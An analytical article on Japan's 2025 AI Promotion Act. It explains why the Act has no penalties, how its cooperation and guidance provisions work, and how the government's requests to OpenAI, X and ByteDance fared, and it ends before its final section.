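# From voluntary cooperation to enforceable duties in Japan's AI Promotion Act

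## The 2025 Act and the choice to leave out sanctions

Japan's AI Promotion Act is the country's first general law on artificial intelligence. It gives companies that use AI in their business a duty to cooperate with government measures but sets no penalty for refusing. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would give the state stronger powers and introduce penalties, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government plans to submit the bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament. As of early December 2026 the revision is still an outline, and the 2025 text remains in force.

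### What the Act is for and how it is built

The Act begins with promotion and devotes most of its text to it. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), opens by describing AI as a fundamental technology for Japan's economy and society. Its stated purpose is to promote AI research and use in a planned way, to benefit citizens' lives and the national economy. It defines AI broadly, as technology that substitutes by artificial means for human cognition, inference and judgement, together with the information systems that run on it.

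Article 3 lists the basic principles. Japan is to keep the ability to develop AI at home and make its AI industries more competitive, partly for reasons of national security. Policy is to cover every stage from basic research to daily use, and Japan is to seek a leading role in international cooperation. Only one of the article's five paragraphs deals with harm. It lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible results of wrongful use, and calls for transparency and other necessary measures.

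The Act has 28 articles in four chapters. After the principles, the first chapter assigns responsibilities to the national government, local governments, research institutes, businesses and citizens. The second lists the state's tasks, including sharing computing facilities and data, training specialists, writing guidelines in line with international norms and studying cases of misuse. The third provides for an AI basic plan, which the cabinet adopts. The fourth creates the AI Strategy Headquarters, which drafts that plan and coordinates policy across the ministries. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and all other ministers are members.

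Very little of the Act concerns companies directly. In *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on Japan's AI legislation, the law firm One Asia Lawyers counted only one of the 28 articles as addressing them in substance. This is Article 7, which contains the duty to cooperate. The Act consists mainly of instructions from the Diet to the government. That helps explain why the absence of penalties caused so little trouble in drafting, since there was hardly any conduct to penalize.

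The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025. The government promulgated it on 4 June, and most provisions took effect that day. The chapters on the basic plan and the Headquarters took effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the law as an "innovation-first" blueprint and a marked departure from Japan's earlier soft-law approach. Both descriptions are fair, although the Act departs less from that approach than one might expect of a law.

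### Why the expert panels stopped short of penalties

Two advisory bodies developed the policy behind the Act. The government set up the AI Strategy Council in May 2023 and added the AI Institutional Study Group in July 2024, whose members included lawyers, academics, industry representatives and a consumer adviser. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired both. After hearing about fifteen researchers, companies and other witnesses, the two bodies published their interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February 2025. *AI新法を読み解く*, a commentary on the bill by the lawyer and study group member Fukuoka (2025), recounts that the cabinet approved the bill and sent it to the Diet on 28 February, less than four weeks after the report.

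The panels started from the worries that Japan had fallen behind on AI and that the public distrusted it. According to figures from a 2024 government white paper cited in the interim report, 9.1% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 56.3% in China, 46.3% in the United States and 34.6% in Germany. Among companies, the share was 46.8% in Japan and above 84% in both the United States and China. In a survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought that existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed. About 77% wanted regulation, which placed Japan in the middle of the 17 countries.

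The figures on low use supported a light touch, but those on distrust supported rules. The government argued that people would take up AI more readily if they felt safer with it, so one law could address both problems. In *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, the Cabinet Office said the aim was for Japan to become the "friendliest country to develop and utilize AI".

The panels then had to choose whether to use hard law (binding legal rules), soft law (guidelines and other norms without legal force), or both. Japan had so far relied on soft law for rules specifically about AI. The main text was a set of guidelines for businesses that two ministries issued in April 2024, based partly on principles that the G7 countries had agreed in 2023 under Japan's presidency.

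According to the interim report, a law with penalties makes compliance easier to secure because public bodies can compel it, but it may hold back the field it regulates. Such a law is also slow to make, because rules that restrict people's rights have to be clear, and working out their scope takes time. Guidelines can keep up with the technology and do less damage to innovation, but they depend on voluntary compliance. The panels placed a third option between these two, a law that states duties without penalties, and the Act took this form. They argued that a statutory duty exerts some discipline on companies at home and abroad even if it carries no sanction.

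The weakest of the arguments that turned the panels against penalties was that Japanese companies have a reputation for taking legal compliance very seriously, so a new regulation might make them hesitate more than necessary over research and new services. In the public consultation, the electronics industry association JEITA objected that the habits of domestic firms were a poor premise because foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. This is a strong objection. If Japanese firms are unusually cautious, that is a reason to go easy on them, but it is weak evidence of how a developer in California will respond to a request from Tokyo. The panels did recognise the issue elsewhere in the report, where they held that any system should cover foreign companies too.

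They concluded from this that government should in principle respect the autonomy of businesses and regulate by law only where it cannot expect voluntary effort to be enough. This rule shaped the Act. Where a sector already had its own law, ministries should use that law first. Medical devices, self-driving cars and essential services would stay with the ministries that already supervised them.

To show what existing law covered, the panels made a table of AI risks and the statutes that applied to each. The criminal code had already been applied to people who used generative AI to write a computer virus, or to invent a female character and use her to swindle money. The only risk with no law listed was that humans might lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. The draft also listed no law for harmful relationships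 between people and chatbots, but the panels added the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention after a member of the public suggested it.

The protections in the table are weaker than they first appear. For fraud and cyberattacks, the listed offences mostly punish the person who commits them, after the event, and do not require the model's developer to take precautions. The panels noted the danger of AI being used in cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but left it to the ministries concerned to examine what more was needed. The revision now under discussion centres on these risks.

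The panels still saw two reasons to pass a law. The first was to give the new headquarters a statutory basis for coordinating ministries. The second followed from their own rule, because whether voluntary effort is enough depends on facts held largely by the companies. The government would need to know how firms develop and deploy AI, and what went wrong after a serious incident. It could not learn this without the firms' help, so the panels recommended a legal basis, but only for requesting that help.

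Japan had no settled foreign model to follow. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes heavy duties on others. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order had required developers of the largest models to report to the government, but his successor revoked it on 20 January 2025, two weeks before the panels finished. At the panels' joint meeting in December 2024, one member welcomed the draft as a Japanese model distinct from the European one and the best policy for the time being, according to the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024).

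Some members at that meeting were less content. One, speaking about consumer protection, described fake online shops and investment scams that used deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people), and asked for strict legal regulation of such fraud. Another, speaking for business, preferred to start from existing law and guidelines and to debate hard law only for gaps already identified sector by sector. Closing the meeting, Matsuo rejected the simple opposition between hard and soft law and praised the design as a way to react quickly. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told his ministers to prepare a bill.

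Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, had made a similar case to the study group that August. In his slides, *「AIのリスク」と制度的対応についての意見* (2024), he argued for a suitable mix of hard and soft law. He warned that any regulation would probably be too strict or too lax while Japan had little experience of using AI and finding its problems. That argument weakens as Japan gains experience. His view still matters because he now chairs the group drafting the revision.

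### What the public asked for

The government took public comments on the draft report from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. The published results, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), list 4,557 comments, with 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 companies and other organisations. Individuals commented most on the passage about hard and soft law, submitting 975 comments on it.

Many of the individuals wrote that existing laws and guidelines were not enough and that AI needed regulation with penalties, which the panels had decided against. They asked for a duty to disclose training data, because developers were using creative works without permission, and for measures such as digital watermarks against deepfake pornography and defamation. Some complained that the panels did not include people whose works were used as training data.

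Companies and associations worried more about burdens. They asked for clear definitions, protection of trade secrets and consistency with rules abroad. Amazon wanted the government to request only the minimum information that a specific risk required. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, warned that penalties could discourage research and proposed relying on duties and responsibilities to secure compliance instead, which is close to what the Diet enacted. The newspaper publishers' association, by contrast, wanted mandatory disclosure of training data. SoftBank, the telecoms group, said that some foreign companies might weigh the risk of penalties against their profits and operate in grey areas, and it asked for the same regulation at home and abroad.

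The secretariat replied to most of these comments that it took note of them, but it did change some passages. The final report adds that, in its guidelines, the government should consider ways to reduce harmful outputs and should support a suitable degree of transparency about training data. The secretariat answered the calls for penalties by pointing to existing criminal law and adding recent cases to the report, but it did not change the report's position on sanctions. The number of comments is not a reliable measure of public opinion, because people chose whether to write in and individuals sent more than two comments each on average. Still, the government had received calls for penalties before the bill existed.

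The Diet took a similar position to the panels. The upper house's cabinet committee attached a resolution (*人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議*) to the bill, asking the government to give full weight to the benefits of adopting AI as well as to minimising risk. The resolution also asked for research on alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human ethics, values and purposes.

### The review clause and the bodies now at work

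The Act leaves room to reconsider the choice to omit sanctions. Article 2 of its supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international trends and other social and economic changes, and to take whatever measures it finds necessary. The government therefore decides whether anything changes after the review, and the clause sets no deadline. In their interim report, the panels had already recommended that the government consider revising the system or building a new one if new risks appeared that existing frameworks could not handle.

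On 14 July 2026 the cabinet adopted its second AI basic plan, which, as One Asia Lawyers noted, calls for "active and constant" review of the system, including the Act. A working group began that review on 28 October 2026, seventeen months after the Diet passed the law. The online newspaper 日本時事新聞, in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), reported that the group was acting in line with the review clause and saw no need to change the basic policy of promoting AI.

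Shishido chairs the seven-member working group. It belongs to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and handles administration for the AI Strategy Headquarters. The expert panel on AI strategy sits above the group. *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a set of Cabinet Office slides from November 2025, summarises the panel's deliberations up to that point. The working group circulated a first outline of its conclusions on 18 November 2026 and met again on 27 November. Neither body can make law, so the government has to draft the bill and the Diet has to pass it.

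The AI Safety Institute (AISI) does the technical work. Japan founded it in February 2024, after Britain and the United States had set up similar institutes, and placed it within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. AISI develops methods and criteria for testing whether AI is safe, writes testing guidance and evaluates models. Under the working group's outline, the revised law would expand AISI's role, but the group has not yet decided how far.

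## What cooperation, guidance and naming mean under the current Act

Four articles of the AI Promotion Act govern most dealings between the state and an AI company. Article 7 covers cooperation, Article 13 guidelines, Article 16 investigation and advice, and Article 25 requests from the AI Strategy Headquarters. None of them allows the government to issue an order, compel a report or impose a fine. Their wording differs, and many of the reasons appear in papers that the Cabinet Office wrote in December 2024 and January 2025 for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the legal office that examines government bills before the cabinet approves them.

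### The duty to cooperate

Under Article 7, in Japanese Law Translation's English version, a business that uses AI "must cooperate with the measures implemented by the national government" and with those of local governments. The article covers anyone who intends to develop or provide AI products or services, or to use AI in business in some other way, so it applies to a bank with a chatbot as well as to the developer of its underlying model. Under Article 8, citizens "are to endeavor" to learn about AI and to cooperate, which amounts to a lighter duty to try. Article 6 has similar wording for universities and other research institutes.

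The drafters modelled the Act on a 2014 law on health and medical strategy, under which companies only had to try to cooperate. The Cabinet Office's December 2024 paper set the two texts side by side and added a 2018 law on adapting to climate change as a reference for the article on citizens. The wording on cooperation developed as follows.

| Group | Earlier law used as a model | Draft of December 2024 | Act as passed |
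|---|---|---|---|
| Research institutes | No duty to cooperate (health strategy) | Must cooperate | Are to endeavour to cooperate |
| Businesses | Must endeavour to cooperate (health strategy) | Must cooperate | Must cooperate |
| Citizens | Are to endeavour to cooperate (climate adaptation) | Must endeavour to cooperate | Are to endeavour to cooperate |

By January the drafters had relaxed the duty for research institutes but kept it for businesses. The December draft had listed private developers of AI systems among the research institutes. The January draft removed them from that list and put people who develop AI products or services under Article 7, so the "must" still applied to commercial developers but no longer to universities. The two groups can still overlap, because the drafters regarded the distinction between research and use as relative.

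The Legislation Bureau asked why businesses "must" cooperate. The Cabinet Office answered on 20 January 2025 that wrongful or careless use of AI can lead to the harms listed in Article 3, and that businesses expect to profit from a technology with these dangers. They may therefore have a responsibility to cooperate with measures meant to ensure proper use. The Cabinet Office's main explanatory paper that month had given another reason: businesses connect research with the rest of society and so play a very important part in spreading the benefits of AI. That reason would justify a duty to help promote AI, while the answer to the Bureau would justify a duty to help control it. Article 7 is broad enough for both, since it refers simply to the government's "measures".

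The same breadth makes the duty hard to enforce. A measure could be a questionnaire, a training programme or a request for accident records, and the article specifies no authority, deadline or form of reply. Regulatory laws usually let an authority order a company to do a specific thing and make it an offence to disobey. Under this Act, officials cannot turn the general duty into a specific order, and a company that does not cooperate faces no legal penalty.

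The government is unlikely to be able to enforce the Act's duties through the courts. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled on a suit by the city of Takarazuka to stop a company from building a pachinko parlour in breach of a local ordinance. It held that the state and local governments cannot sue simply to make someone perform an administrative duty unless a statute allows such a suit. The AI Promotion Act has no such provision.

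Article 7 may still influence companies. An official who asks for information can cite a statute, and a company's legal department may find it easier to approve a reply to a statutory request than a favour to a ministry. But it is doubtful whether such a vague duty would excuse a company for breaking a confidentiality promise to a customer to answer the request, and a cautious company could give that as a reason to withhold information.

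### The national guideline

Under Article 13, the government is to draw up guidelines in line with the intent of international norms, and to take other measures needed for the proper development and use of AI.

The Legislation Bureau questioned the word "norms" because the main examples were the principles and code of conduct that the G7 agreed in the Hiroshima AI Process, its joint work on AI rules. The Cabinet Office replied that the word also covered future norms and existing treaties on subjects such as intellectual property. It added that a law setting out principles could use the word loosely. The official commentary on Japan's 2021 digital society law already included the OECD's AI principles under a similar phrase, and the foreign ministry had confirmed that those principles were not legally binding. The drafters argued in the January explanatory paper that existing international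 norms do not necessarily require states to impose binding rules on their people, so Japan could respond with a non-binding guideline.

The government consulted on a draft guideline from 5 to 11 December 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, it received 377 comments, 69 of them from organisations. Some respondents wanted a duty to build in technology that identifies AI-made content, which the draft requested only "as necessary". Others feared that developers would have to identify and deal with the owners of enormous amounts of data, and wanted to leave the matter to companies. The AI Strategy Headquarters adopted the guideline on 19 December.

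The guideline covers everyone with responsibilities under the Act, including the state. Cabinet Office slides on the draft outline list what businesses and research institutes should pay particular attention to: setting up internal governance for AI, making their systems sufficiently safe, being transparent enough to earn trust, planning for continuity of service, and considering the people whose data AI depends on. The stated purpose is to encourage voluntary and active efforts.

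Ministries then pass the guideline on. In a circular of 3 March 2026, the health ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to tell its members about it. A hospital that read the guideline and changed nothing would face no penalty under the Act.

One Asia Lawyers nevertheless warned companies not to assume they can do nothing because there is no hard law. In the firm's view, this guideline and the government's separate guidelines for AI businesses, last updated in March 2026, set the standard of conduct in practice. The advice is sensible because a customer can write a guideline into a contract, and a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care could treat the guideline as evidence of what careful companies do. In either case the legal force would come from the contract or from negligence law, so a guideline would have little legal effect on a company that has no such contract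 and faces no claim.

The slides also show that the government intended AISI to test models against criteria based on its guidelines. AISI's findings would inform investigations under Article 16, and the government would revise the guidelines in response. At that stage AISI supplied testing tools and was only planning to evaluate models. The Act does not mention AISI or give anyone a right of access to a model. AISI can test whatever a developer offers to the public, but it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model or see internal records.

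### What Article 16 allows

Article 16 gives the government three tasks. The first is to gather information on trends in AI at home and abroad. The second is to analyse cases in which developing or using AI for a wrongful purpose or by inappropriate methods has infringed people's rights or interests, and to consider countermeasures. The third is to give "guidance, advice" and information to research institutes, businesses and others, or take other necessary measures, based on what it learns.

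The drafters had modest plans for the first task. Their January paper mentioned surveys, such as questionnaires on how companies and public bodies develop and use AI. For the second task, they planned to inquire into each case and study how to respond. They did not explain how an inquiry would proceed if the company being investigated refused to take part.

The same paper gives examples of wrongful purposes and inappropriate methods, in connection with the similar wording in Article 3:

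- A developer trains a model on ways of writing computer viruses so that people without expertise can produce them.
- A developer knowingly leaves a pirate site in its training data and takes no steps to stop the model from producing copies of existing works.
- A fraudster generates another person's voice.
- An employee types customers' details into an AI service without finding out who will see them.

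In every example, someone acted badly or carelessly. An accident with a model whose developer had taken proper care would fit the wording poorly, even if it hurt people.

The article became narrower during drafting, except in one respect. The December text referred to cases "relating to" infringement of people's rights or interests, and the Cabinet Office explained that the government would also investigate when there was merely a risk of infringement. The January text, which the Act kept, referred to cases in which infringement had occurred and added the condition about purpose or method. But it also extended the article to harm from research and development, as well as from use.

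The change became important in the current review. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) describes the minutes of the working group's first meeting, which do not identify speakers. One recorded opinion was that voluntary information gathering under Article 16 works in some places and fails in others. Another was that the article presupposes an infringement and is not punitive, which raised the question whether the state could ask for a report when there was only a risk.

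The limit applies only to the analysis of cases. Officials can still ask about a danger that has harmed nobody yet, either as part of gathering information on trends or as one of the "other" studies that the article permits. The drafters also expected the government to issue alerts about cases that might infringe people's rights. Removing the limit would give officials a clearer reason to ask, but a company could refuse as easily as before because officials would still have no power to demand reports.

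The first paragraph of Article 25 allows the AI Strategy Headquarters to request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and other public bodies. The second allows it to ask anyone else for cooperation when particularly necessary. The drafters intended this second power mainly for consulting outside experts. It creates no duty to answer, so a company that received such a request would be in much the same position as under Article 7.

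### The freedom to decline guidance

Article 2 of Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 defines administrative guidance as a request, recommendation or advice by which an authority asks a specific person to do or refrain from something, without making a legally binding decision. Under Article 32, the authority must rely on the recipient's voluntary cooperation, and officials must not treat people unfavourably for not following the guidance. Under Article 35, officials must make the purpose and content of the guidance clear and say who is responsible for it. A recipient of oral guidance can ask for it in writing, and officials must normally agree.

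These rules respond to an old complaint that Japanese ministries controlling permits or subsidies could make informal requests that no company dared refuse. The 1993 law still let officials make requests but barred them from retaliating against anyone who refused.

Advice to a particular company under Article 16 fits this definition, and so does a letter requesting information from that company, because in both cases the government asks a specific recipient to act. The AI Promotion Act contains no exception to the rules on guidance. The Article 13 guideline is different because it is addressed to everyone, but an official who urged one company to follow it would be giving guidance in the ordinary sense.

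Under Article 7, a business "must cooperate" with the government's measures, yet under the Administrative Procedure Act it may decline guidance that forms part of them. The better reading is that a company that ignores guidance may fall short of its Article 7 duty but remains protected from unfavourable treatment for doing so. The government could argue that Article 7 takes priority as a special rule for AI, since the Administrative Procedure Act gives way where another statute provides otherwise. That argument looks weak because Article 7 attaches no consequence to refusal, and one would expect a law that removed people's protection against retaliation to do so explicitly.

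How far the protection goes depends on the facts. Officials would very probably break the rule if they barred a company from a computing facility shared by the state under Article 12 of the AI Promotion Act because it had ignored their advice on content filters. A breach would be less clear if they barred the company for failing to report accidents and the facility's terms of use had always required every user to do so. Officials could then say they were applying a condition the company had known about from the start.

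### Where naming comes from

No article of the AI Promotion Act provides for publishing the names of companies, though the government had planned to include such a power. On 20 January 2025, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Disclose Names of Malicious AI Biz* that the bill would allow the state to name businesses that used AI for crimes or human rights violations. According to Jiji's Japanese report, the government would first investigate malicious cases that existing laws could not deal with, then give the business guidance and advice, and after that could publish its name and warn the public. The bill would contain no penalties or orders to improve.

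The Act provides for investigation and guidance but does not mention publishing names. The drafters' explanation of Article 16 refers only to alerts about particular cases. Naming therefore rests on the government's interpretation of Article 16, whose closest wording is "provide information" and "other necessary measures". A minister's statement in the Diet can show how the government interprets those words, but it cannot add a power that the text lacks.

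The interpretation is plausible for a genuine warning. After a mass food poisoning outbreak in 1996, the health ministry announced that radish sprouts might be the cause, and growers sued. The Tokyo High Court held in 2003 that the ministry had not needed an express legal basis, because it had published its findings to inform the public, not to penalise anyone. The court still awarded the growers damages because the ministry had announced an uncertain finding in a misleading way. By that reasoning, officials could name an AI service to protect its users, provided they did not misrepresent how certain their findings were.

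Naming a company to punish it for refusing guidance is much harder to justify. The Diet can authorise this through legislation, as it did in the law on employing people with disabilities, which allows the labour minister to publish the fact that an employer has ignored a formal recommendation. The AI Promotion Act has no such provision. Naming a company as a reprisal would also come close to the unfavourable treatment that the Administrative Procedure Act forbids.

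A warning differs from a sanction in its purpose. A sanction is a consequence that the law attaches to wrongdoing, and the law normally limits its size and gives the accused a chance to respond. A warning is meant to benefit the people who read it, and the damage to the company is a side effect. The distinction may matter little to the company, because lost business, unlike a fine, has no upper limit, and winning an appeal does not bring customers back.

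How much a company fears being named depends on its customers. A listed firm that sells office software to banks has much to lose, because banks check their suppliers and can move to a competitor. The anonymous operator of a website for fake pornography has no reputation to protect, and publicity might bring the site visitors. A developer whose model thousands of other firms have built into their products may lose little at first, because those firms cannot replace it quickly. Naming is therefore likely to work best on companies that already had commercial reasons to answer the government's letters.

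### A letter without a reply

A hypothetical case shows how these rules work together. A company in Osaka runs an app that turns photographs into videos. Parents complain that pupils have used it to make sexual videos of their classmates. The Cabinet Office writes to ask the company how many complaints it has received, what filters it uses and whether it has changed them. It requests an answer within two weeks, but the company does not reply.

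The company has probably failed in its duty under Article 7, if the inquiry counts as one of the government's measures. Silence is the clearest form of refusal, since no one can argue that a partial answer was enough. The Cabinet Office can write again, but it cannot fine the company, order it to reply or send inspectors to its offices.

The investigation can continue without the company. The case clearly falls within Article 16 because the pupils' rights were infringed and someone used AI for a wrongful purpose. Officials can interview parents and schools and ask AISI to test the app. They may well establish that its filters do not work, but they will not learn from this how many complaints the company received or whether its managers knew about the problem and did nothing.

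Officials could then advise the company to block such videos, and the company could ignore the advice. Officials could also warn parents about the app by name, because a warning that did not name it would be useless. The warning might mention that the company had not answered questions about its filters, since this is true and relevant to anyone deciding whether to trust the product. A notice that reported only the failure to reply would be difficult to defend, because it would give parents no information about the danger and would look like punishment for not answering. If the police suspected a crime, they could seek a search warrant, but that power comes from criminal procedure and does not depend on whether the company answered the Cabinet Office.

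Now suppose the complaint concerns a danger that has not yet caused harm. A former employee reports that the company's unreleased language model gives workable instructions for making a nerve agent, and nobody has used them. The government has no infringement to analyse, so its letter has to rest on the general task of gathering information. The company can leave this letter unanswered too, with the same legal result. This time officials have no victims or schools to interview and no public product to test, and almost everything they need to know is inside the company.

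## How voluntary cooperation worked in practice

Five weeks after the Act came fully into force, the government asked OpenAI to stop its new video generator from infringing Japanese copyrights. It made similar public requests to X in January 2026 and to ByteDance in February. Press reports at the time did not describe any of these requests as a formal step under Article 16, though in the first two cases politicians or officials treated the Act as a possible next step. The working group has since disclosed that the government carried out an investigation under Article 16 and that some companies did not cooperate. The government does not have to announce such investigations, so there may have been others.

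### OpenAI and Sora 2

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that turns written instructions into video with sound. Users soon posted clips with characters from Pokémon, Dragon Ball and Mario, according to Comics Beat. On 6 October, the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to take measures against copyright infringement. Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025) reports that Minoru Kiuchi, then minister for intellectual property strategy, disclosed the request four days later.

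Under OpenAI's opt-out system, people could use a character unless its owner objected. Masaaki Taira, the digital minister, said on television on 12 October that the government had asked the company to get permission first and to let owners request the deletion of videos (The Japan Times, 2025). He also wanted a way for owners to be paid when someone used their characters.

The government does not appear to have formally used Article 16 here. The request came from the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat, as Comics Beat noted, and a different secretariat handles the Act. Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and member of parliament for the governing Liberal Democratic Party, had already warned of "serious legal and political problems". He suggested the government could invoke Article 16 if the violations continued, according to The Decoder. A year later he was a state minister at the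 Cabinet Office, the rank below minister, and spoke at the opening of the working group's first meeting.

Under Article 16, officials could have asked OpenAI to explain Sora 2's basic specifications, its filters and its handling of deletions, according to heise online's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos*. The answers would have helped officials judge whether the safeguards could work, which made these questions more useful than a general appeal to respect copyright. But OpenAI could have declined to answer. The Cabinet Office needs a special power to compel a company to do something but not to ask, so heise online's claim that Japan had no legal basis for its request is too strong.

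OpenAI began moving in the direction the government wanted before the request arrived. On 3 October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would give rights holders finer control over their characters, closer to an opt-in system, and would try to share revenue with them. These promises covered much of what Taira described nine days later. OpenAI had not publicly answered the Japanese request when heise online reported on it. The request may have added to the pressure on OpenAI to keep its promises, but nothing in the sequence of events suggests that it prompted them.

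### X and Grok

The second case involved more serious harm. In late December 2025, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people to show them in little clothing. For *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, examined a sample of 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. It reported that about half showed people in minimal clothing, most notably women.

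On 16 January Kimi Onoda, by then the minister for AI strategy, said that the government had called on X to act against AI-generated sexualised images. The Cabinet Office made the request as the body responsible for the AI law, and also asked X to report how it planned to deal with the problem. If nothing improved, the government might issue guidance under the Act, according to Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026), carrying a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo.

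Guidance under Article 16 was therefore still only a possibility on 16 January. The available reports do not establish whether the request itself was formally an investigation under the article. The case fitted the article's wording well, and asking a company for its plans is an obvious way to study a case. But Article 16 prescribes no form for an inquiry, and Kyodo mentioned the AI law only in connection with possible guidance.

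Onoda said X had not replied to the Cabinet Office by then. She said the government would examine "all possible options, including legal measures" if the situation did not improve, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Anything stronger than advice or a public warning would have required another law or a new one.

By that time Grok was already producing fewer of these images on X. AI Forensics found that the share showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reported that late on 14 January xAI, Musk's AI company, said it had made changes to prevent users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. But AI Forensics found that people could still make far more explicit images through Grok's own website and app than through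 X.

The reports give the date of Onoda's announcement but not of the Cabinet Office's request to X, so the Cabinet Office may have written before these changes. Even if it did, Japan probably deserves little credit for them, because Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok, according to Invezz (2026), and Britain's online safety regulator had opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

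The British regulator, Ofcom (2026), welcomed X's new measures on 15 January but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong and what X was doing about it. British law allows Ofcom to demand information and fine companies that withhold it. The Cabinet Office wanted similar information from X but could not compel an answer. It is unclear from that week's reports whether X later supplied the plan.

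### ByteDance and Seedance 2.0

Four weeks later the government raised copyright again, this time with the Chinese company ByteDance. Its new model, Seedance 2.0, could generate videos from uploaded images and clips, and people were using Japanese works without permission. On 13 February Onoda, who was also responsible for intellectual property strategy, said the government could not overlook this. It planned to find out what was happening and seek improvements while working with the company, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Minister Onoda Raps ByteDance’s New AI Video Model* (2026).

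Some reports made the intervention sound more forceful. *ByteDance faces Japan scrutiny over AI clips using copyrighted characters* (Kwaak, 2026) said the government had "directed" the company to act on illegal content, and Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* described an official probe. Neither description shows that the government issued a binding order, which the AI Promotion Act does not allow. The reports also don't identify Article 16 as the basis for the inquiry.

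On Monday 16 February, three days after Onoda spoke, ByteDance said in a statement that it respected intellectual property and was adding safeguards to Seedance. The quick reply is not clear evidence that the Japanese approach worked, because Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures all sent letters that month demanding that ByteDance stop infringing their copyrights. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) presented the promise of safeguards as a response to that legal pressure.

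Axios reported on 20 February that the studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association, had told ByteDance that the association needed "far more than general statements" and was still finding infringing videos. The clearest result of the first week was thus a promise to add safeguards, which ByteDance made while companies able to sue for damages were making the same demand as Japan.

### The refusals and the government's own verdict

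The working group's draft outline of 18 November 2026 contains the clearest official statement that cooperation had failed. According to 日本時事新聞, the group wrote that "some businesses" had not cooperated with a government investigation under Article 16. The group did not identify the companies or explain what the government had asked them.

The evidence does not show that X was the company in question, though its silence in January makes it an obvious candidate. Onoda said only that X had not yet replied, and it may have done so later. The investigation could also have been a survey unrelated to any particular incident, since Article 16 covers general information gathering as well as the study of individual cases. The difference matters because a company that ignores a long questionnaire may simply have other priorities, whereas one that withholds records after people have been hurt leaves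 the government unable to establish what happened.

The outline also omits the number of companies approached, so the refusal rate is unknown. "Some businesses" suggests that others cooperated. The companies that refused may have wanted to protect trade secrets or avoid admitting fault, or they may have thought the request too broad. The remedy would depend on the reason. A clearer request and a promise of confidentiality might persuade a company worried about its secrets, but not one that wanted to conceal a failure.

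At the working group's first meeting, on 28 October, one member said that voluntary information gathering worked only in some places and that it might be time to use hard law for certain disclosures, according to minutes reported by 日本時事新聞. The minutes do not record which places the member meant.

Members of the expert panel above the working group had seen some of the difficulties much earlier. At its meeting on 5 December 2025, shortly before the government adopted its national guideline, Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, asked for clarification of how the guideline related to Article 16. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he called for continuous monitoring of how far companies followed the guideline and for a forum where influential companies could share information with the government. He also suggested linking the guideline to government procurement,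 which would give companies a commercial reason to follow it.

Akiko Murakami, the director of AISI, likewise wanted thorough monitoring and warned that the guideline would remain empty theory without concrete measures. She said AISI had less money and fewer staff than its counterparts abroad and should aim to double both. The shortage affects voluntary cooperation because officials need people who can test a product if the company will not explain it, and who can tell when a company's answer is incomplete.

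Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC wanted firms to benefit from showing that they were using AI properly. She proposed giving them credit for voluntary transparency and efforts to reduce risk, in addition to collecting reports of accidents. Her proposal addresses a weakness in Article 16, under which a company that hands over embarrassing information gets no legal benefit and may prompt a public warning. Rewards would work best on firms that have a good record to show, and would do less to persuade a company to reveal a dangerous failure.

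Ikegai, Naganuma and two others who attended that December meeting are now members of the working group. The group's outline would keep existing laws and guidelines as the normal response to AI risks and add binding rules only for a narrower set of dangers. The group has not concluded that voluntary measures failed everywhere. The refusals are evidence against relying on cooperation for information the state urgently needs, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a voluntary guideline can improve ordinary business practice.

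### What the few public cases can show

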